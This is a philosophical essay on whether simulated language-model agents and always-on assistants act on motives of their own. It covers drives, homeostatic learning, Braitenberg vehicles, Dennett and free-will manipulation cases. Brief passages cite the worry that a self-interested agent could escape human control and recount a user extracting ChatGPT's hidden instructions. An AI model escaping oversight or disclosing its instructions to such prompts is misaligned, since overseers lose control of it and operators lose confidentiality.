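### How much the test can show

The test excludes even the enactive theorists' own robots. Froese and Ziemke describe simulated robots that Di Paolo evolved to approach lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within a set range. Whenever a neuron left the range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots steered away from the lights, which pushed neurons out of range, so the rule began changing their connections. Some eventually went back to approaching lights, although nothing in their evolution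 had prepared them for the swap.

This robot's neural connections changed when its neurons left the acceptable range, whereas low energy only adds a phrase to John's prompt. Froese and Ziemke still deny that the robot had needs of its own, because the range came from outside. Nothing guaranteed either that the robot would find lights when its neurons stayed within the range. Froese and Ziemke value such robots as models of one part of agency, and a drive variable can be useful in the same limited way. In the unfinished draft *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, Barandiaran (2003) proposes using a few "essential variables" to stand in for an animal's whole metabolism, provided they guide changes in how the animal responds to its surroundings.

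An agent doesn't have to be alive to meet the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a habit, or a pattern of activity in a nervous system, might sustain itself closely enough to have its own norms. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could form an identity beyond that of the organism, and Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss artificial agents whose values would rest on self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, treat failure as a loss of coordination among an agent's goals and its ways of acting, which can happen without anything dying. So artificial agents could meet the enactive view's conditions, but John's nap isn't a habit of this kind, because napping does nothing to sustain his tendency to nap.

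The weakest point in the argument is the step from precarious existence to needs that are one's own. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that this step isn't logically necessary, and they defend it on the ground that it makes their theory more coherent. But if medicine made a woman indestructible, her wish for company would surely still be her own. An enactive theorist could answer that loneliness would still disturb her, since Barandiaran and colleagues count a tension or imbalance as a threat even when it doesn't directly endanger life. That answer is fair, but it makes survival less central than Jonas's comparison suggests. The remaining claim is that an unmet need must make some difference to the one who has it, and John doesn't meet even that condition unless a phrase in a prompt counts as a difference.

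### Learning what a need is for

Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers a reply to the argument about names. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, which the designer usually defines. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, in a 2014 paper on reward and physiological stability, calculated the reward from the state of the body instead:

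*D* = (sum over all needs of |target − current level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

reward = *D* before the action − *D* after it

The drive, *D*, is a single measure of how far the body is from its targets, and *n* and *m* control how steeply *D* grows as the body moves away from each one. If both are 2, *D* is the straight-line distance between the body's current state and its target state.

John's gaps are 5 for food and 3 for company, so his drive is √(25 + 9), or 5.83. A lunch that closes the food gap lowers his drive to 3, for a reward of 2.83, while a chat that adds two points of company gives a reward of 0.73. If he followed the first lunch with a second that put him three points over his food target, his drive would rise to 4.24 and the reward would be −1.24. D2A would score the second lunch as 0, because it doesn't count any excess.

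In this design, the agent learns for itself which actions help. A homeostatic learner would come to eat when its food level was low, even if everyone called that level G0034, because eating had raised it before. This answers much of McDermott's complaint, since the agent has learned to act on the number, whatever it is called.

Learning also lets an agent act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin used their model to reproduce experiments in which rats received repeated doses of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The rats learned to raise their body temperature in response to a signal that came before the dose. John also eats lunch before he is hungry, but he does so because the language model was trained on text about people who eat at noon, not because he has learned from missing lunch.

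When a researcher puts the formula into a program, someone still types in the list of needs, the targets and the exponents. If the target for company were zero, the agent would learn to avoid people as efficiently as it now learns to find them. The formula replaces the order to have lunch with a much more general order to keep certain numbers close to certain values. A critic would say that the learner has gained a great deal of what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy, but no motivational autonomy. The argument about stakes also still applies, because if the agent failed completely, its numbers would be bad but the program would keep running.

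### Machines that can really fail

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio tried to supply the missing stakes in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). They ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and suggest that it should have the goal of preserving itself. Engineers normally make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio propose making them vulnerable, with soft bodies full of sensors that can detect damage, so that the machine has to look after its own condition. They didn't build such a robot.

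Unlike John's energy, a number in this soft robot would measure something physical, such as damage to its skin. John's energy is 2 because the program sets it to 2, and a user can make it 10 by typing. If a user changed the robot's number, the damage would still be there.

Froese and Ziemke's discussion of EcoBot-II, a real robot, suggests how enactive critics might respond. The robot gets its electricity from microbes that digest food such as plant matter. If such a robot gathered its own food, foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power the foraging. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge this circle and think such a robot is in a slightly more precarious position than one with a battery. They still hold that the requirement to keep its energy up comes from outside, because the robot doesn't produce itself as a metabolism does. Man and Damasio's robot would face the same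 objection, since its skin would come from a workshop.

The objection that the designer chose the targets is less convincing for a vulnerable machine than for John. A designer can give John any hunger threshold. A robot that aimed for an empty battery would soon stop, so its body limits which targets are workable, much as an animal's body does. One could add that evolution set the animal's targets. The designer still chooses whether the robot responds to damage, and could just as easily build one that measured every tear in its skin and carried on regardless. Damage would matter to whether the robot kept working, but the designer would still have added the robot's concern about it.

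### Curiosity as an incentive

The same dispute arises over drives that have nothing to do with a body. Researchers often give learning agents an "intrinsic motivation" such as curiosity, typically by adding a bonus to the reward:

total reward = reward for the task + weight × bonus for novelty

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call this an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. They say it gives the agent an incentive to find solutions that also have some desirable characteristic, such as covering a part of the problem it has rarely explored. In theories of human creativity, the motivation that matters is an interest in the task itself, which can lead a person to choose a different task or reframe the current one.

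Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument extends easily to drive variables. Substituting "close to the target" for "rarely explored" makes homeostatic reward another incentive to produce a quality that the designer wanted. The argument doesn't depend on how good the results are, because they separate the creativity visible in a product from the creativity of the process and person behind it. An agent could therefore make important discoveries and still lack the second kind.

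Their claim that current agents work only on external inputs is less convincing, because D2A chooses its own activities all day without a request from anyone. But it can't drop any of its eleven desires or add a twelfth, and the point about designer-chosen qualities applies to that limit.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also set a standard for intrinsic motivation that a drive variable alone could not meet. They hold that people experience intrinsically motivated actions as self-endorsed, and they link the failings of present agents to a lack of consciousness. If they are right, a record of an agent's behavior, however spontaneous it looked, could not settle whether its motivation was real.

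They doubt that anyone should want an agent that really follows its own interests. It might spend its time on something enjoyable and useless, or escape human control. The designers of a simulated town have a milder form of the same problem, because John Lin might never open the pharmacy if he could decide for himself what was interesting.

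## The view that apparent initiative is easy to build and easy to over-read

Defenders and critics of built-in drives disagree about when a drive makes an agent's goals its own. Supporters of the third position hold that unprompted activity reveals little about what is inside an agent, because very simple machinery can produce it and because people readily see wants in anything that moves as if it had them. They can accept that some agents have initiative, but they deny that unprompted activity is a good way to tell which ones do.

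### A complete program for eating lunch

The following program has one falling number, one threshold, one action and one clock. It contains no language model.

1. At 6:00, set food to 5.
2. Every hour from 7:00 to 22:00, take 1 from food.
3. If food is now 3 or less, eat, which adds 4 to food.

| Time | Food after the hourly fall | Eats? | Food afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 4 | No | 4 |
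| 8:00 | 3 | Yes | 7 |
| 9:00 | 6 | No | 6 |
| 10:00 | 5 | No | 5 |
| 11:00 | 4 | No | 4 |
| 12:00 | 3 | Yes | 7 |

The pattern then repeats, with meals at four in the afternoon and eight in the evening. If the program moved a small figure on a screen, a viewer would see the figure go to the kitchen four times a day, apparently by its own decision. But the clock started each meal, and whoever typed the three lines supplied the goal. The program did not select the activity, because there was only one.

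The figure is easy to make more lifelike. Suppose food has a one-in-four chance of losing a point every quarter of an hour, and the program checks it each time. Meals are still four hours apart on average, but the gap now has a standard deviation of about an hour and three quarters, so lunch is early on some days and late on others. If the program also has a number for company, and a rule to deal with whichever number is lower, the figure will sometimes visit a friend while it is hungry. Working out these rules from the resulting days alone would be much harder than writing them.

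### Tortoises and vehicles

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter got similar behaviour in the late 1940s from machines that didn't store a number. *An Imitation of Life* (1950) describes two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, usually called tortoises because of their shells. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact, two motors and two vacuum tubes, which Walter compared to a pair of nerve cells.

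Walter fixed the light sensor to the steering column, so it always faced the same way as the front wheel. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the wheel, and the tortoise wandered in loops while its sensor swept the room. A moderate light switched the motor off, which left the wheel pointing at the light, so the tortoise drove towards it. Very bright light switched the motor on again, and the tortoise veered away.

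The hutch for Walter's robot tortoises contained a charger and a bright lamp. When a tortoise's battery was full, the glare repelled it at the door. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, and it drove in and recharged. It looked as if the tortoise went home to feed when it was hungry, although Walter had given it no rule about hunger or home.

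The tortoises' behaviour in front of a mirror surprised people more. Walter had fitted each one with a small lamp, only to show when the steering motor was running. When the sensor detected the lamp's reflection, it switched the steering off. That put the lamp out, so the steering started again and the lamp came back on. As this cycle repeated, the tortoise jigged and flickered at its reflection. Walter remarked that the same behaviour in an animal might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness.

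The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the general argument in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. Some of his imaginary vehicles have two light sensors at the front, wired to two driven wheels at the back. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor reads 5 and the left reads 3. Suppose also that if light speeds the wheels up, each wheel's speed equals the reading it receives, and if light slows them down, the speed is 10 minus the reading.

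| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, light speeds wheels up | 3 | 5 | Turns away from the lamp | Fear |
| Crossed, light speeds wheels up | 5 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp and accelerates | Aggression |
| Same side, light slows wheels down | 7 | 5 | Turns towards the lamp and comes to rest | Love |
| Crossed, light slows wheels down | 5 | 7 | Lingers, then turns away towards other lamps | Exploration |

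Braitenberg called his conclusion the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. The builder of a vehicle knows what is inside it and only has to see what behaviour follows, while an observer has to infer the mechanism from the behaviour. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't tell which one is there just by watching. Braitenberg added that people who try this tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

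His argument can be put in terms of probability. How far unprompted activity should raise our confidence that an agent has motives of its own depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of the activity if it has such motives ÷ chance of the activity if it doesn't

Suppose we are 10% confident that an agent has motives of its own. We expect unprompted activity from 95% of agents with such motives and from 80% of agents without them, whose designers wanted them to look lively. The activity is then 1.19 times as likely if the agent has motives, so seeing it raises our confidence from 10% to just under 12%. The percentages are made up, but the evidence will be weak whenever simple machinery produces the activity almost as reliably. Behaviour that simple machinery rarely produces would be much better evidence.

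### A setting for free will

The closest ancestor of Humanoid Agents and D2A is the computer game *The Sims*, which Will Wright designed and Maxis released in 2000. The player looks after a household of characters with eight motives: hunger, comfort, hygiene, bladder, energy, fun, social contact and the state of the room. The motives decay over time, as drive variables do.

Each object advertises what it offers, so a fridge advertises food and a bed advertises energy. The program scores the advertisements against the character's present motives and picks one of the best. Because this information is stored in the objects and not in the characters, the designers can add a new object to the game and the existing characters will start using it at once.

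Robert Zubek, a game programmer, described a scoring rule for characters of this kind in *Needs-Based AI* (2010):

score = sum over all needs of *A*(level now) − *A*(level after the action)

*A* is a function that falls steeply at first and then flattens out, such as 10 divided by the level. Suppose a character has 20 points out of 100 for food and 40 for fun, and that a snack and a television programme each offer 30 points. The snack scores 10/20 − 10/50, or 0.30, and the television scores 10/40 − 10/70, or about 0.11, so the character eats. Another snack would then score only about 0.08, so the character turns on the television. Anyone watching would probably say it had satisfied its hunger and now wanted entertainment.

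The game also has a setting called Free Will. When the player switches it off, the motives keep falling and the fridge keeps advertising, but the characters mostly stand and wait for commands. This is nearly an ablation, and it shows that falling motives alone don't produce initiative. A character also needs a step in the program that regularly checks the motives and acts on them.

D2A appeared 24 years later and follows much the same sequence of falling numbers, candidate activities, predicted effects and a choice. Its real advance is that nobody has to write the advertisements, because the language model can already supply what people use a fridge for. This gives D2A a far wider range of activities, but it doesn't make it any more impressive that D2A starts them.

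### Triangles that bully

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people can see intentions in the movements of simple shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), they made a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, nearly always people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. When Heider and Simmel asked a second group what kind of person the large triangle was, most thought it was aggressive.

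The triangle was even simpler than the lunch program, with no number, threshold or clock inside it. However, the study doesn't show that the students believed the triangle wanted anything. People also call storms angry, and a story may have been the quickest way to describe the film. The students were right to see a pattern, since two psychologists had planned the movements. The movements did reflect real goals, but those goals belonged to the psychologists. Critics of hand-set drives make roughly the same point about John Lin's nap.

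Simulated agents probably make over-reading easier. Heider and Simmel's students had to supply the motives themselves, whereas a character run by a language model can write that it is exhausted and needs to lie down. We normally treat such a remark from a person as good evidence of how they feel, but a model trained on human writing can produce it just because the word "tired" is in the prompt.

### When a goal gives the best prediction

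The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that describing an agent by its goals is often not a mistake. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict it will do whatever serves those wants.

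A chess player can often guess a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen, though nobody could predict the move from the computer's voltages and few people could from its code. Dennett holds that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, then the system really has them, and there is no deeper fact to look for. He doesn't extend this to a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is would tell us nothing about it that we didn't already know.

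Attributing a desire to the lunch program is not much more useful than attributing one to the lectern. We can predict every meal to the hour from the program's three lines, and less accurately by assuming that it wants to avoid hunger. Suppose the kitchen closes from eleven until two. Someone who wanted to avoid hunger would eat at ten, but the program has 5 points of food at ten and does nothing. It tries to eat at noon and fails because the kitchen is closed.

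D2A is different because it uses a language model, and nobody can work out from the model's billions of internal numbers what it will do next. If John Lin runs on D2A with a satiety of 2 and plenty of company, the best way to predict his behavior is to assume that he is hungry and will look for food. By Dennett's standard, we may say that John wants to eat.

But by the same standard, the stored desires add little. The Smallville version of John Lin had no drive variables, yet anyone could have predicted that he would want breakfast. Knowing an agent's desire values improves the prediction mainly when they are unusual, which fits the result that D2A did better from random starting values but not clearly better on an ordinary morning.

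Dennett's argument also justifies describing an agent as wanting something only where that description predicts its behavior correctly. From "John wants food", a reader can correctly predict that he will look for food. The reader would also expect him to become weak or distressed if he found none, but in Humanoid Agents, at least, he keeps serving customers when his fullness is zero. On this account, over-reading means using the description to make predictions that fail.

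To tell real pursuit from apparent pursuit, one has to change something as well as watch. A viewer who sees a chase in the film of the triangles might predict the next second quite well. But if someone could place a wall between the two triangles, the film would carry on exactly as before, whereas a real pursuer would go round the wall.

### If eating made the agent hungrier

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that links situations to actions) if its actions affected the world in a different way. They point out that researchers who model the safety of AI systems often assume which parts are agents, and they use their definition to derive a method for discovering agents from data.

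We can apply this definition to the lunch program by changing its third line so that eating removes a point of food instead of adding four. At eight o'clock the program has 3 points, eats, and drops to 2. At nine it falls to 1, eats again, and drops to 0. It then eats every hour until ten at night, for 15 meals instead of 4. The program eats more when eating lowers its food, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

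The older machines also fail to meet the definition. If someone swapped the wires of Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle, it would flee from lamps and never correct itself. A character in *The Sims* responds to what the fridge advertises, so it would still go to the fridge if a designer made the food useless but left the advertisement unchanged. In contrast, Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic learner would meet the definition, because meals would start to earn it negative rewards and it would learn to avoid them. An agent therefore doesn't need a language model to meet the definition.

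D2A would probably pass if someone told it about the change. If the description of John's world included the fact that food there makes people hungrier, the model would presumably predict that lunch would lower his satiety and choose another of its three candidate activities. If a researcher changed the effect without mentioning it, the outcome is harder to guess. It would depend on whether the results of earlier meals reached the model's prompt and whether the model gave them more weight than everything it had learned about lunch. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran neither test.

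This is better evidence than unprompted activity, because fewer simple mechanisms can produce it. But the behavior again comes mostly from the model rather than the stored desires, since a character without them might well skip lunch too if told that food makes people hungrier.

The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. If eating had always removed food, the lunch program's author would have written a different third line, so the program adapts only if we count its author too. This fits Luck and d'Inverno's view that ordinary programs serve the goals of autonomous programmers. However, a system that adapts may still be pursuing someone else's goal, as an assistant does when it looks for another restaurant for its user because the first is full.

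### What wakes a personal agent

The same question now comes up about consumer products. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes setting up a dot, one of OpenAI's personal assistants, after years of scepticism about agents. Without further input, the dot began sending observations that, the reporter writes, "have honestly amazed me". Another user, Hoeijmakers (2026), writes in *ChatGPT Dots* of already using AI to automate recurring tasks and struggling at first to see what was new, but beginning to see a difference after a few days.

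OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, *Introducing dots*, calls dots "always-on agents". More detailed descriptions are of checks and triggers, rather than the constant thinking about an owner that the phrase suggests. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI as saying that between conversations a dot reads the apps its user has connected, with tools that can't change anything. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, also mentions scheduled checks. Events can start the work too. According to OpenAI's statement in Reynar's article, dots at the company begin investigating as soon as a bug appears in Slack, the workplace messaging service.

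OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a closely related feature. A task can run at set times, up to once an hour on paid plans. It can also run when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. To create such a task, the user describes it in ordinary language and reviews three fields called Trigger, Condition and Prompt. These correspond closely to the lunch program's clock, threshold and action, though the ChatGPT feature has no number that falls in the background.

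When ChatGPT first offered scheduled tasks in January 2025, Willison (2025) got it to print its own instructions and found that it defined recurring tasks in iCalendar, the standard format for calendar appointments. The app triggers are newer, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in August, in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*, that paid accounts could use them. A dot's background work probably starts in the same way, but this is an inference, because OpenAI's page on scheduled tasks doesn't mention dots.

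Published documentation leaves less to infer about why an agent acts. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, a user can type a command telling the agent to check a deployment every ten minutes and report any meaningful changes. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the program waits until the conversation is idle and the interval has passed, then inserts the instruction as an ordinary user message, in the same form as one from a person.

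OpenClaw's heartbeat works similarly, and its owner never sees the runs in which nothing needed attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the program also discards any remark of up to 30 characters that accompanies the model's all-clear code word. At OpenClaw's usual interval of half an hour, the model runs 48 times a day. If two of those runs produce a message, the owner sees two well-timed messages but not the other 46 runs. A complete log would look more like someone working through a checklist every half hour. OpenAI is adding a similar view for dots, which Ortiz says will show their background work and let users stop or redirect it.

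Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) similarly describes an agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas". According to Fast Company Middle East, Meta says Muse continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, and contacts the user if there is news or a step to approve. An agent with event triggers would behave this way, but other designs could too.

A timer doesn't rule out other causes of an agent's behaviour, however. In an example that Reynar takes from OpenAI, an early tester's dot found that its owner had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice. A timer or a trigger may explain why the dot was looking at that moment, but not how it identified the missing invoice. To do that, the model had to relate several pieces of information to something the owner would want. Still, the timing of the message isn't evidence that the dot had been worrying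 about its owner's income.

The goals mostly come from the user. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells people to give the dot a goal and share the context, and says they can choose what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* advises them to run a task in a chat and refine the result before telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. In Castelfranchi's terms, these assistants have a good deal of executive autonomy but no obvious motivational autonomy.

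Some unrequested activity comes instead from a developer's decision about what users should receive. For example, OpenAI says that connecting a bank account to ChatGPT can automatically create a task that sends the user a weekly summary of their finances. A user who never set up the task could easily think the assistant had taken an interest in their spending.

### Tools, agents and real effects

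Starting things unasked seems a poor test for separating agents from tools. It would make the lunch program an agent, and it would make a tool of a coding assistant that works for hours on one request and changes its approach whenever a test fails. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a more useful result, because only the coding assistant adjusts when its actions stop working. Wooldridge and Jennings had goal-directed behaviour in mind when they wrote of "taking the initiative", and a clock supplies the initiative but not the goal-directed behaviour.

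Unrequested actions can still do harm. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The shop has to deal with that request whether a desire, a timer or a person prompted it.

Nobody would say the lunch program has an appetite, but it could still cost someone money. Suppose its owner connects it to a delivery service, so that "eat" means ordering a $15 meal. It normally spends $60 a day. If a fault then stops the deliveries from registering, its food level never rises again, and the program places an order every hour from eight in the morning until ten at night, for a total of 15 orders and $225.

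The safeguards on these products therefore apply to actions rather than motives. OpenAI limits event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour for each user, and a task pauses if it needs approval to send a message or change outside data. The hourly limit would not have stopped the lunch program, which never ordered more than once an hour, but a request for approval would have stopped it at the first meal.

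## Whether it matters who set the drive and whether the agent can change it

A shop that receives an unwanted refund request doesn't need to know whose goal was behind it, but that does matter to anyone asking whether John Lin's nap was his own idea. Critics of built-in drives point out that people typed in his energy settings, and defenders reply that none of us chose our basic drives either.

### The parity argument

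The defenders' reply is a parity argument, since it holds simulated agents to the standard we already apply to people:

1. People did not choose to have hunger.
2. A person who makes lunch because she is hungry can still be acting on her own initiative.
3. So the fact that an agent did not choose a drive doesn't, by itself, rule out initiative.

Both premises are hard to deny. If we had to choose our motives before we could act on our own, we would need an earlier motive for that choice, and nobody could act on their own. But the argument only removes one objection to calling the nap John's own, and gives no reason to call it that. It removes the same objection for the three-line lunch program, which didn't choose its falling number either.

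A critic can also accept all three steps and say that they miss the point. Three people chose John's tiredness to get a certain kind of behaviour, whereas nobody chose human hunger. On this view, it matters that somebody else set John's drive, not that he didn't set it himself. Philosophers of free will have tested this idea with stories in which a planner sets a person's motives.

### Diana and Professor Plum

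In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. She works out that a zygote with a particular make-up will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think rationally about whether to bring the event about and decide to do it. She creates that zygote in his mother. Thirty years later Ernie, who is sane, well informed and self-controlled, brings the event about.

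Mele's zygote argument, as Fischer (2011) quotes it in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, has three steps:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

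Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step.

Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, and in each one Professor Plum reasons his way to killing Ms White. Pereboom starts with a case in which Plum seems plainly not responsible, then removes one suspicious feature at a time and argues that each removal makes no difference to his responsibility (Mickelson 2017, in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*). The rough equivalents for John Lin in the last column below are not Pereboom's.

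| Case | What shapes Plum's reasoning | Rough equivalent for John |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists produce his every mental state, moment by moment, with a radio-like device | A user types in a new energy value or plan at every step |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him in advance to be often, but not always, selfish | The designers set the decay rates and let the program run |
| 3 | Overbearing parents trained him rigorously | A company trained the language model to be cooperative |
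| 4 | The ordinary causes that shape anyone in a deterministic universe | None, since every simulated agent has a designer |

These stories are about moral responsibility, which requires more than initiative. A cat that pushes a glass off a table acts on its own initiative, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. Ernie could likewise have acted on his own initiative without being responsible for what he did. The stories would support the critics of built-in drives only if they showed that a planner removes an agent's initiative as well as its responsibility.

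Case 1 probably does show that. If scientists produce each of Plum's thoughts as he has it, the reasoning seems to be theirs. Demetriou (the same philosopher as Mickelson, under another surname) is among those who reply that this Plum may not even be an agent (*The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, 2010). Pereboom can rely on Case 2 instead, but nobody intervenes in that case once Plum's life is under way, and it is much less obvious that his decision belongs to anyone else.

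Fischer accepts that there is no relevant difference between the planned case and the ordinary one, and starts from the ordinary one. If a couple conceive Ernie by accident, their intentions clearly have no bearing on whether he acts freely thirty years later. The adult Ernie would be no different if they had wanted a baby, a baby with certain traits, or even a baby who would one day perform this act. Fischer then imagines a fertility clinic where a random-number generator decides whether a robot implants a zygote in the mother. If Diana sneaks in and implants the same zygote herself, with plans for its future, Fischer cannot see how that could affect Ernie's responsibility. He concedes that someone who starts from Diana's case can reason in the other direction, and calls the result a stalemate.

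D2A comes close to Fischer's clinic. Wang, Chen and colleagues' program randomly pairs each of a character's traits with a word such as "slightly" or "extremely", and a fixed table turns the pair into a target. An extremely sociable Alice gets a target of 9 for company, and a slightly sociable one gets 7. If a researcher had typed in the 9 instead and everything else stayed the same, Alice would visit the same neighbour at the same moment because of the same gap. It is hard to believe that the visit would be her own idea if a random draw set the target but the researcher's idea if a person did. For initiative, at least, Fischer's side of the stalemate seems stronger.

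A critic might still deny the second step of Mele's argument by pointing out that Diana planned one specific act and made sure it happened. That would separate Ernie from John, because Wang, Chiu and Chiu never planned a nap at three o'clock, and the model's output could have been coffee instead. But another designer could have chosen exactly the same settings because he wanted the pharmacy to close for a siesta. The critic would then have to say that the nap was John's own in one run and not in the other, although everything in the two runs was identical. The designer's plan may well determine who should apologise to the customers, but it doesn't seem to determine whether the nap was John's own.

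The last, bleaker reply comes from Mickelson and the philosopher Neil Levy, who think manipulation cases are really about luck. In their view, nobody creates the self from which they act, so nobody can act freely, whether or not determinism is true. If so, parity between people and John holds because neither can act freely.

None of this gives John the ordinary adult ability to deliberate, which Mele and Pereboom stipulate for Ernie and their other characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) similarly points out that the puppets, wind-up toys and simple robots to which people are compared lack minds. The manipulation cases suggest that the designer's involvement doesn't disqualify John, but something else still might.

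### A person who could step in

Pereboom's first two cases distinguish between where a motive came from and who controls it afterwards. John doesn't meet Castelfranchi's condition that nobody else can set an agent's goals directly, because anyone running the simulation can rewrite his plan.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests that this condition is too strict. Jones is deciding what to do while Black watches, able and ready to take over if Jones starts to make a choice Black doesn't want. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether Jones could have done otherwise, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black had the power to control the choice but didn't use it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having a power is different from using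 it.

By the same reasoning, John's nap was still his own if a researcher could have changed his energy but left it alone. The experiment by Wang, Chiu and Chiu is different because it froze a character's mood for a day, so the label "angry" stayed whatever the character did to calm down. That is closer to Plum's first case, and it is a good reason not to attribute the bad temper to the character.

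### Wanting to have the desire

In 1971, Frankfurt also proposed an account of what makes a desire one's own that doesn't depend on where the desire came from. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug but also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says his will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for someone who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care whether he should want it.

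This account doesn't require an agent to be able to change its drives. A woman who fasts for religious reasons stays hungry all day without letting hunger determine what she does. Nobody can decide to need less sleep, so it would be unfair to mark John down merely because he can't edit his decay rate.

D2A's characters look a lot like wantons. The model picks whichever activity best serves the desires, and no separate step lets Alice conclude that her wish for company takes up too much of her life. Humanoid Agents leaves slightly more room for such a judgement, because the model can answer no when the prompt mentions tiredness. If John had resolved to stop napping at work and the prompt included that memory, the model might turn down the nap for that reason. Frankfurt's standard therefore favours Humanoid Agents, although Luck and d'Inverno's favoured D2A.

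But a designer can install an endorsement as easily as a drive. Pereboom holds that Plum meets Frankfurt's condition even in Case 1, since scientists who can produce any mental state can also make him approve of his own desires. John's designers could do the same by adding a sentence to his opening description saying that he is glad to be a man who rests when he is tired. The model would presumably then portray him as approving of his rest. It would be very odd if that sentence turned the designers' idea into his, so how an agent came to approve of a desire must matter too.

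### Goals that come from experience

The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil propose filling this gap with the agent's own history. They wanted a definition of agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), they write that the first goals of any autonomous system come from its designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". They treat programmer and nature alike, as in the parity argument.

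They add a condition that the parity argument lacks. Three factors must shape what an agent does: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible actions, and its surroundings. Its actions must also change these factors, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. They give the example of a capuchin monkey that learns from others to get food by cracking things open with a stone, then starts trying to crack open objects it has never seen another monkey open. Some octopuses find that they catch more prey alongside certain fish, and may then go looking for those fish.

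Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a single-celled organism doesn't meet this condition, because its reactions depend on its kind and not on anything it has learned. On their view, a simulated character with a memory could therefore meet the condition even though a bacterium doesn't. Barandiaran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their bacterium.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use John Lin, a character in Smallville, as an example. They read his opening paragraph as the source of his first goals and his memory stream as his history. They also point to the Valentine's Day party, where the guests acquired plans they hadn't had that morning. They conclude that these characters fit the model inside the simulation and could arguably be called genuine agents there.

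Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that systems built on language models are not yet agents outside the simulated town of Smallville. The Smallville characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew, and the two researchers doubt that the design would cope with an open world. They suggest combining it with something like Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to search the web, write code and run chemistry equipment. Coscientist can act on the physical world, but it keeps no history from one experiment to the next.

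The party is weak evidence for new goals. The octopus looks for fish because hunting with them worked, but a guest who accepts an invitation has not learned from a result. The guests' plans may also come more from the model's trained agreeableness than from their own histories. It is also unclear why an agent should need the physical world to form new goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that a simulation fixes the effects of every action beforehand. That limits what an agent could discover, but the agent could still form a goal from its own experience.

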